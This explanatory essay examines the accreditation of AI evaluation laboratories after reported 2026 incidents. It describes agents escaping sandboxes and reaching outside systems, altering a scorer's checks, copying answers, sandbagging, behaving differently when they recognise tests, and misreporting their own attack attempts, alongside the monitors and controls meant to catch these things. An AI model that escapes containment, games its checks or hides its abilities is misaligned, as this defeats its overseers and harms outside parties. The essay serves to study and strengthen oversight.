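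If the laboratory no longer meets the requirements, the accreditation body can suspend all or part of the accreditation until the laboratory corrects the problem. It can also permanently remove part of the accreditation's scope or withdraw the accreditation. These measures stop the laboratory from issuing further accredited results, but they don't identify which earlier results were wrong.

Model releases are much more frequent than assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. At one release date every three weeks, there would be about 35 release dates between two assessments two years apart. September may have been unusually busy, but even one important model a quarter would mean eight releases between assessments.

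A single new model could make the assessment obsolete, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network suggests. Yearly visits would help with drift, but a laboratory that passed in June, when METR was testing Sol, might have been unprepared for Astra in September.

### What the testers changed after the incidents

None of the organisations involved in the 2026 incidents waited for a scheduled review. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. Several teams, with support from the NCSC, tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluation activity, and described the changes as the first phase of continuing work.

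Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is also expanding manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans a clearer process with its customers for documenting each exercise and its assumptions, which should help prevent misunderstandings like the one it had with Anthropic. Monitoring will remain difficult because models in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

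Anthropic resumed its external cyber tests only after it had changed the infrastructure and put additional controls into operation, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. A new classifier looks for agents that probe the environment aggressively, try to escape or unexpectedly gain internet access. It can block an action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. If the classifier works as described, it could have stopped the Mythos 5 run in time.

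OpenAI assessed workloads one at a time before letting them restart. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), responders are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue.

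OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity to its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Replaying an incident is a good way to check that the same failure would not recur unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about new failures, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this one. Better evidence came from a real breach in September, when a training agent reached the internet through a misconfiguration in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, the hardening, which had begun about two months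 earlier, did not prevent the breach.

In each case, the organisation decided for itself when to restart, though AISI had the NCSC's help. On 16 October, NIST and two other US agencies published practices that make this decision more demanding. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies advise operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart, and that senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risk. An accreditation body could make following that advice a condition for lifting a suspension, with the laboratory supplying the test results as evidence.

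In its best-practice post of 12 October, AISI wrote that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. A model changes continually during training, so assessing an environment once per released model may be too late. In September, OpenAI recommended attacking sandboxes with checkpoints, saved copies of a model partway through training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that a safety analysis should come first. A checkpoint gives testers an adversary close to the model they will have to contain. It may still be weaker than the finished model, so the test leaves a gap, but a much smaller one than a test with last year's model would.

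### Validity up to a stated level of capability

As models get stronger, an accreditation body could limit an accreditation to systems below a stated level of capability. No AI testing scheme appears to have publicly adopted such a limit. The closest precedent is an internal OpenAI rule that requires the company's expanded monitoring whenever a model of "Sol capability or higher" is trained or evaluated with tools. OpenAI extended the rule to all of Astra's tool use after deciding that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

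For the repair test, the limit might refer to the five-level container escape benchmark from Marchand and colleagues. The scope could cover agents that solve no task above level three with a budget of 100 million tokens. If a new agent solves a level-four task, the laboratory can't issue accredited results for it until an assessor has tested the environment against an adversary of that strength. The limit has to include the budget because the same model may solve harder tasks with more tokens.

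A single score can be a poor guide, however. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270. If a certificate covered models with horizons up to 24 hours, whether it covered Sol would depend on how METR counted cheating. A cautious rule would exclude any model whose plausible range crosses the limit. The laboratory would also need several measures, because a model could be bad at escaping from containers but good at persuading people to run its code.

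To find out whether the certificate covers a new model, the laboratory could first measure the model's capabilities in an environment with no network card, shared storage or other connection. If the result is below the certificate's limit, the model can move to the environment with a package server. An offline test may understate what the model can do with a connection, so the limit needs a margin.

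### What should trigger a reassessment

A capability limit doesn't deal with drift, and calling in an assessor after every change would be impractical. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Event | What the laboratory does | What the accreditation body does |
|---|---|---|
| A new run in an unchanged environment | Compares the settings, probes each path, checks that target names are still fictional | Samples these records at the next visit |
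| A new service, tool or software version | Also lists and tests the new paths | Reviews the change, and visits if it alters the boundary |
| A model above the stated level | Measures it offline and has a comparable adversary attack the environment | Decides whether to raise the level |
| A containment breach or evidence corruption | Stops, preserves the evidence and identifies the affected runs | Suspends the affected scope until it has evidence of a repair |

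The laboratory can automate most of its work in the first two rows, and Irregular already recommends revalidation before each run. The third row follows a principle that some developers have accepted for their own documents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Accreditation could likewise set a maximum interval between reviews and require an earlier review after certain events.

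### A flaw found after three months

Suppose that on 2 June the laboratory behind the repair test discovers that a configuration mistake it made on 2 March let agents write to the folder containing the scorer's checks. Fixing the mistake takes an hour, but the laboratory must also tell its clients which results it affected.

It uses the run manifests to narrow the search in steps:

| Group | Runs | Source |
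|---|---|---|
| All runs since 2 March | 12,000 | Job records from the computing cluster |
| Runs with the faulty configuration | 4,800 | Run manifests |
| Those scored with checks that the agent could change | 3,000 | Run manifests |

The laboratory scored the other 1,800 runs on a separate machine with the original checks, so the flaw could not have changed their results. File logs survive for 2,000 of the 3,000 exposed runs and show that the agent changed a check in 40 of those runs. The other 1,000 logs are gone because the laboratory deletes logs after 60 days.

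One client received a report of 800 passes in 1,000 runs, or 80 per cent. Of those passes, 20 came from runs in which the agent changed a check, and another 50 from exposed runs without logs. Counting the 20 as failures lowers the score to 78 per cent. If all 50 unlogged passes were false too, the score would be 73 per cent, so a client that required 75 per cent can no longer tell whether the agent qualifies.

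The laboratory could repeat the 70 doubtful runs if the developer still offers the same version of the model. But a repeat won't show what happened the first time. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop similarly noted that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. The laboratory should therefore report the new results separately.

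The calculation depends on the agents being unable to write to the logs. If they could, the 1,960 exposed runs that look clean would be as doubtful as those without logs, and the lowest possible score would be the score with every exposed pass counted as false.

How long a laboratory keeps its logs also matters. ISO/IEC 17025 ties record retention to the laboratory's contracts and doesn't set a fixed number of years. Anthropic's January breach came to light in August, so a laboratory that deletes its logs after 60 days could not have investigated a similar breach discovered that late. A scheme could require laboratories to keep logs for at least as long as clients may rely on the result.

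The search also has to start from a complete list. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that Anthropic missed transcripts in July because pressure to publish quickly limited its preliminary analysis and led it to rely on searches by AI agents. Comparing the manifests with the cluster's job records, as in the example, guards against such omissions by revealing jobs that have no manifest.

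Even a complete list won't help if the laboratory defines the flaw too narrowly. Irregular attributed its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that the fourth case Anthropic found involved a different exercise from the first three, although the model got out by the same path as in one of them. A search confined to the original exercises would have missed it. The laboratory should search for every run that used the faulty component, whatever the task.

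If the flaw is in containment, the laboratory must also find out whom the agents contacted. It can't learn this by re-running the test, and the people affected may have no contract with anyone involved.

### The right to have past runs checked

ISO/IEC 17025 already requires laboratories to consider how nonconforming work affects earlier results. The commentary in SC Media proposes adding a more specific duty to testing contracts. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run. If it found a serious defect in an environment, it would notify every client whose runs had used the defective part, even if it found the defect during another client's test. Clients could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

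This proposal is sensible, and it takes little work if the laboratory keeps good manifests from the start. Without them, staff have to reconstruct old configurations from whatever logs remain. But a contract protects only the client, and people outside it may rely on published scores, so an accreditation scheme should extend the duty to correcting those scores.

Some flaws will also affect several laboratories. In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask for an international body for containment standards and for published records of containment failures. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a sandbox based on AISI's evaluation framework and copied answers from GitHub. This doesn't establish a fault in the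 framework, but many organisations use it, and if it had one, a shared record would help them identify which of their own runs were affected.

### Delay, realism and the supply of assessors

These conditions would slow testing. Irregular says developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, after thousands of simulations. Automatic checks can fit into that time, but a new assessment can't. A developer might postpone the release or release the model with less testing, which would be a bad outcome for a scheme meant to improve safety. The developer can reduce the delay by sending checkpoints to the laboratory early, so that the adversarial test is finished before the final model arrives.

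Stricter environments are also expensive. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation used to run the models it monitors. It also reported significant costs and delays to its research, and in August many workloads were still waiting for their environments to meet the new standard.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, raises a different objection, that an evaluator has to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" and real attackers use the internet (Insurance Journal, *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026). OpenAI now believes that frontier training should have no live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because a company can train a model offline and still give it controlled internet access for a particular test. An accreditation could cover offline and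 connected tests separately, with a lower capability limit for the connected ones.

Assessors would be scarce, and reassessing only for models that exceed the stated capability level would require far fewer of them than reassessing for every release. Suppose that 20 laboratories each test 12 new models a year and that each reassessment takes two assessors five days. Reassessing for every model would take 2,400 working days, or about 11 full-time assessors at 220 days a year. If only three of each laboratory's 12 models exceed the capability level, the total falls to 600 days, or fewer than three assessors. Even a few may be hard to recruit, since AI developers want the same people.

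Assessors may also be unable to get the models they need as adversaries. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. ITPro cites reports that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their 22 September models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by 12 October. An assessor in AISI's position before then would have had to use older models, and a reassessment with those might not justify raising the limit.

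A laboratory that expects to lose its accreditation over an incident has a reason to conceal it. OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters made the incident public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. An accreditation scheme could supply one and punish concealment more severely than the incident itself. For example, it could suspend only the affected tests when a laboratory reports a breach promptly, and withdraw the whole accreditation when a laboratory hides one.

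## What an accredited environment allows one to conclude

Suppose the laboratory behind the web-service repair test has kept its accreditation and reports that the agent passed 800 of 1,000 runs. A client that wants to let the agent work on its own web services may rely on five claims, and the accreditation directly supports only one of them, that the laboratory is competent.

### Five claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond the claim above it |
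|---|---|
| The laboratory is competent | An accreditation body's assessment of its staff, methods and past reports |
| The environment met its requirements when assessed | An examination of this configuration, including probes from inside and attacks by an adversary |
| This run was not tampered with | The run's manifest, a log that the agent could not change, and a review of the transcript |
| The test measures what it is said to measure | Evidence that a pass means a working repair and that the planted faults resemble real ones |
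| The model is safe to deploy | Evidence about other harms, real users and safeguards, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable |

No claim in the table guarantees the next one. An environment that passed its assessment in June can produce a corrupted score in July, so evidence about a run has to come from that run. Remote attestation provides only a small part of that evidence.

A run without tampering can still measure the wrong thing. The laboratory planted its faults in small services that it wrote itself, whereas the client's services may be ten years old and badly documented. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises the same problem for attack success rates, the share of attacks that draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and examines when such a rate measures safety. If an attack works 10 per cent of the time, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a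 success rate of 10 per cent, while one that allows ten will report about 65 per cent for the same model.

Developers usually argue for deployment in a safety case, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines as a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low level of risk. The repair score could be one piece of evidence in that argument. It provides no evidence about whether the agent would leak customers' data, and no one can determine from a measurement how much risk the client should accept.

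### Grading a claim by its weakest support

Most of these claims depend on several kinds of evidence together. As mentioned earlier, Singh and colleagues cap a claim at its weakest necessary support, and they write this weakest-link rule for a claim *D* as:

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), for all *d* in Rel(*D*)

As before, *e*(*d*) is the grade of evidence of kind *d*. Rel(*D*) contains every kind of evidence whose failure would by itself invalidate the claim. Strong evidence requires documented measurements and records that a reviewer can check. Moderate evidence is documented and plausible but lacks something, such as independent replication. Weak evidence is partial or doesn't match the main threat. If the public evidence is too limited to grade, it counts as absent under the rule.

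The repair test might earn these grades:

| Kind of evidence | What the laboratory has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | A sandbox with no network card, failed probes from inside, and a stop command that worked in rehearsal | Strong |
| Records | Complete transcripts and a log outside the sandbox, with the final hash in the client's hands | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Similar results when the laboratory repeated the test, but no repeat by anyone else | Moderate |
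| Adversarial testing | Three obvious tricks that staff tried against the scorer | Weak |

The client would like to conclude that the agent really repairs 80 per cent of such faults, that another laboratory would find the same, and that an agent trying to fool the scorer could not have raised the figure. That claim needs all four kinds of evidence, so its cap is weak. Narrowing the claim raises the cap:

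| Claim | Necessary evidence | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs 80 per cent of such faults, and trying to fool the scorer would not have helped it | All four | Weak |
| Another laboratory would get about 80 per cent with the same agent, tasks and scorer | Containment, records, reproducibility | Moderate |
| In these 1,000 runs, the scorer passed the agent's work 800 times | Containment, records | Strong |

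Even the narrowest claim requires containment, because an agent that escaped could have altered the log. The laboratory may drop adversarial testing for the narrower claims only because those claims don't cover whether the scorer can be fooled. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a kind of evidence merely because its grade is inconvenient.

The narrowest claim is of little use to a client who wants working repairs, but the exercise shows what the laboratory should do next. Another 10,000 runs would leave the cap at weak, but the cap would rise to moderate if the scorer withstood a thorough attack. Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes many tasks with simulated tools. The records are strong, but nobody has shown that the agent's permissions would contain it on real accounts, so the claim that it is safe to use there has no support. The claim that it completes tasks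 with the simulated tools can still stand.

### How a corrupted record raises the grade

Suppose the laboratory now has a language model attack the scorer, and the model writes its own account of the work. It reports 200 serious attempts but made only a few. A reader who believes the account grades adversarial testing as strong, although the evidence deserves weak. In the notation used earlier, where *ê*(*d*) is the grade that a reader infers, the result is

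min *ê*(*d*) = Moderate > min *e*(*d*) = Weak

The apparent cap is no higher than moderate because nobody has falsified the reproducibility evidence. Someone would have to inflate both kinds of evidence to make the broad claim look strong.

The laboratory could also omit adversarial testing from the list of necessary evidence while keeping the broad claim. The cap would then rise to moderate. Every record would still be genuine, so no hash chain would reveal the change. Singh and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of corruption because it affects the argument, and a reviewer can catch it only by comparing the claim with the list.

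### What the rule leaves out

The grades are ordinal, so moderate is better than weak, but by no defined amount, and a strong grade doesn't correspond to any probability that the claim is true. A weakly supported claim may still be true. The rule limits what a reader may infer and doesn't estimate how reliable the system is.

Strong grades throughout would not prove the claim either, because the supports can fail together. The network monitor and the log might both depend on one administrator's password, for instance. A claim with one weak support and three strong ones has the same cap as one with four weak supports, so Singh and colleagues keep the full set of grades alongside the cap. Assessors also have to judge which kinds of evidence are necessary where no standard settles it, and two who disagree can reach different caps from the same records.

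### When the tested item recognises the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that regulators call a defeat device. The software recognised official emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

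The test laboratories' instruments were accurate and their records were genuine, so stricter accreditation would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

An AI model can create the same problem without tampering with the evaluation environment. In the terms of Singh and colleagues, *E*, *C*, *M* and *A* are all intact, but *U* behaves differently when it recognises a test. Good isolation can make recognition easier, since a computer with no internet and no other users looks artificial.

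The Volkswagen parallel is inexact because the company's engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Investigators could also analyse the car's software, but nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its weights.

A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or it could sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform to hide an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model might fail a hacking test on purpose, and that its developer might then protect it too lightly.

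Low scores can also mislead when the model is trying its best. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several attempts. A low score may therefore reflect inability, weak testing or sandbagging, and an intact log isn't enough to tell which. Training the model on examples of the task can expose some hidden ability, but only where people can supply the examples.

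### Measurements of evaluation awareness

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies from 2025. Needham and colleagues found that models can often tell when they are being tested, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that larger models are better at it. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations, the numbers it computes internally, it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

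By 2026, researchers were also comparing tests with real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their reasoning, the models described the situation as a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

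All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in the test. Hsu and Arnesen think the reason is what the models believed the test was measuring. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The explanation is plausible, but nobody assigned the guesses at random, and the runs in which the purpose was obvious may also have been easier. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately.

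In a very tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent without it. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The size of the effect may not be typical, because the experiment used a single task and peralice chose the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier work.

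Anthropic itself reports how often awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines the model's internal state, and a judge decides whether there was such an influence. The judge found one in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no information about the direction or size of the influence. This is a fair complaint, because readers can't tell from the 43 per cent figure alone whether the model would behave better or worse in real use.

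Other research gives reasons not to use models' statements as the measure. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

The measurements also depend on how researchers make them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows that model rankings can change with the model used to generate the examples of ordinary use, a choice that accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in its measurements. A question that works well on one model can also do little better than chance on another. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated, so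 this awareness is not confined to American models.

The repair laboratory could use EvalDetectBench to measure how easily models recognise its tasks as tests, since the benchmark accepts any evaluation compatible with Inspect. The laboratory could also add a line announcing a test to half its tasks. A large difference in scores between the halves would show that the score depends on whether the agent believes it is being tested. A small difference would be less informative, because the agent might suspect a test in both halves.

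Such checks would need repeating. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An accredited laboratory also needs to be free to report no result. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### What a clean red-team result can prove

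Red-teaming means having people or programs search for ways to make a system misbehave. If they find none, the value of that result depends partly on how rare the harm would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates it by comparing two hypotheses, for example that a model behaves harmfully in 1 per cent of tests and that it does so in 0.5 per cent. After *n* clean tests, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

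Λ₀ = (0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With *n* = 520, Λ₀ is about 0.07, so a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, Λ₀ is 0.77, and a clean result lowers those odds by only about 23 per cent.

The number of clean tests required grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm:

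| Higher harm rate (the alternative is half of it) | To halve the odds | To reduce them tenfold | To reduce them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent tests. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean tests can't halve the odds, and Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

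The arithmetic is correct, and the conclusion holds under other choices of hypothesis. A tenfold reduction takes 230 clean tests instead of 458 if the alternative to a 1 per cent rate is a model that never causes harm, and about 2,280 if the alternative is 0.9 per cent. Testing for the rarest harms would still be impractical in either case.

Kaur's most surprising claim is that, for fairly common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This does not show that a clean record can outweigh a proven failure, because Kaur is comparing two results that both point towards safety. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, 520 tests should produce about five failures, so a single failure also favours a lower rate. Kaur acknowledges this in the body of the paper.

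Kaur's audit of eight existing test suites also compares only their sizes, from 250 to 2,100 items, with assumed harm rates. One of the suites measures unnecessary refusals and another is a multiple-choice test. A large enough suite may still contain the wrong questions. In the samples Kaur examined, benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled ordinary users' requests.

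The most useful part for an assessor concerns skilled attackers. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds of danger ninefold, about as much as 4,400 prompts that produced no harm would for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative. To estimate real ones, the red team has to try its methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports the result. An expert's hundred attempts count as a single trial if each builds on the last.

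Evaluation awareness weakens all of these calculations. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test and behave well each time. Even if safe models always pass, a million passed tests would reduce the odds of danger no more than tenfold. Starting from even odds, at least a 9 per cent chance of danger would remain. Only evidence of a different kind, such as observation of real use or examination of the model's internals, could reduce it further.

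### The audit gap

Governments may be asking for conclusions that such testing can't support. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model without that objective. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the access outside verifiers would need to obtain the evidence a rule calls for and the access they have. Access ranges from questioning the model, to reading its documentation, to examining its weights and training.

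Seth and Sankarapu graded 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments by whether an outsider could verify the claims involved. Green means verification is routinely possible, amber means special access arrangements could make it possible, and red means verifiers don't have the necessary access at any scale. They graded 16 instruments amber and 3 red. Singapore's AI Verify is partly green because it mostly tests specific properties such as robustness and bias, and a United Nations resolution has no grade. They conclude that none of the instruments limits itself to claims outsiders can verify.

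The grading is less reliable than the argument behind it. Seth and Sankarapu checked only 4 of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts, and they count four red rows in their discussion, but the table has three. Eight amber rows presuppose only the ability to question the model, which outside evaluators already have, so by the paper's own definition these rows should be green. California's 2025 act is red and the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are amber, although both have the same access code. Seth and Sankarapu also write that the Californian act dropped civil penalties, but the act provides for fines.

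The colours seem to depend on what Seth and Sankarapu think each instrument implies about hidden properties. They read the Californian act's publication duties as assuming that developers can rule out hidden objectives, but acknowledge that a developer can comply without doing so. Part of the gap therefore comes from how they interpret the law.

Their central argument doesn't depend on the table, but it is strongest when a model recognises every test. If the model fails to recognise some tests, varied and realistic ones have a chance of catching it, and a clean record is then limited evidence of the kind Kaur calculates.

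Seth and Sankarapu propose going further by adding evidence from inside the model, such as the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the activations. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. They would run such tests in secure enclaves, set the thresholds beforehand and publish the outcome even if the test failed. They acknowledge that developers could train a model to satisfy the probe. They also doubt that enclaves can handle the largest models, but Pour Demain's trial with a model of about 744 billion parameters suggests that size is becoming less of an obstacle.

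### Why limited assurance is still useful

It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart stress that evaluations establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, so a developer whose model has broken out of a container knows that its security must withstand at least that. Evaluation awareness hardly affects this conclusion, since a model can't demonstrate a skill it doesn't have, but a model can steal the answers or alter the score. An environment that prevents both makes a high score trustworthy, though a low score remains ambiguous.

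Limited evidence is also enough for many decisions. Kaur ties the evidence needed to how bad a wrong decision would be. With even starting odds that the system is safe and a harm rate in question of 1 per cent, 458 clean tests are enough if approving an unsafe system would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and 915 if it would be a hundred times as bad. A client that can quickly undo a bad repair may reasonably accept evidence that would be inadequate for an agent that controls a power station. Seth and Sankarapu likewise consider behavioural testing often adequate for bias, robustness and narrow abilities.

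Even insufficient evidence is better than the developer's word if readers know its limits. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues attach a level to each audit. They also suggest having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat some audits to see whether the results agree. Repetition would be valuable for red-teaming, where the choice of team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's tools can all significantly change the outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

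The strongest objection is that people will read a limited certificate as a general guarantee. Current reporting does little to prevent this. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm measurement that gave exact figures for both the harmful results and the tests. An accreditation body could require every report to state its narrowest supported claim on the front page. For the repair test, that page would state that the scorer passed 800 of 1,000 runs on faults the laboratory had planted, and that nobody had yet seriously tried to fool the scorer.
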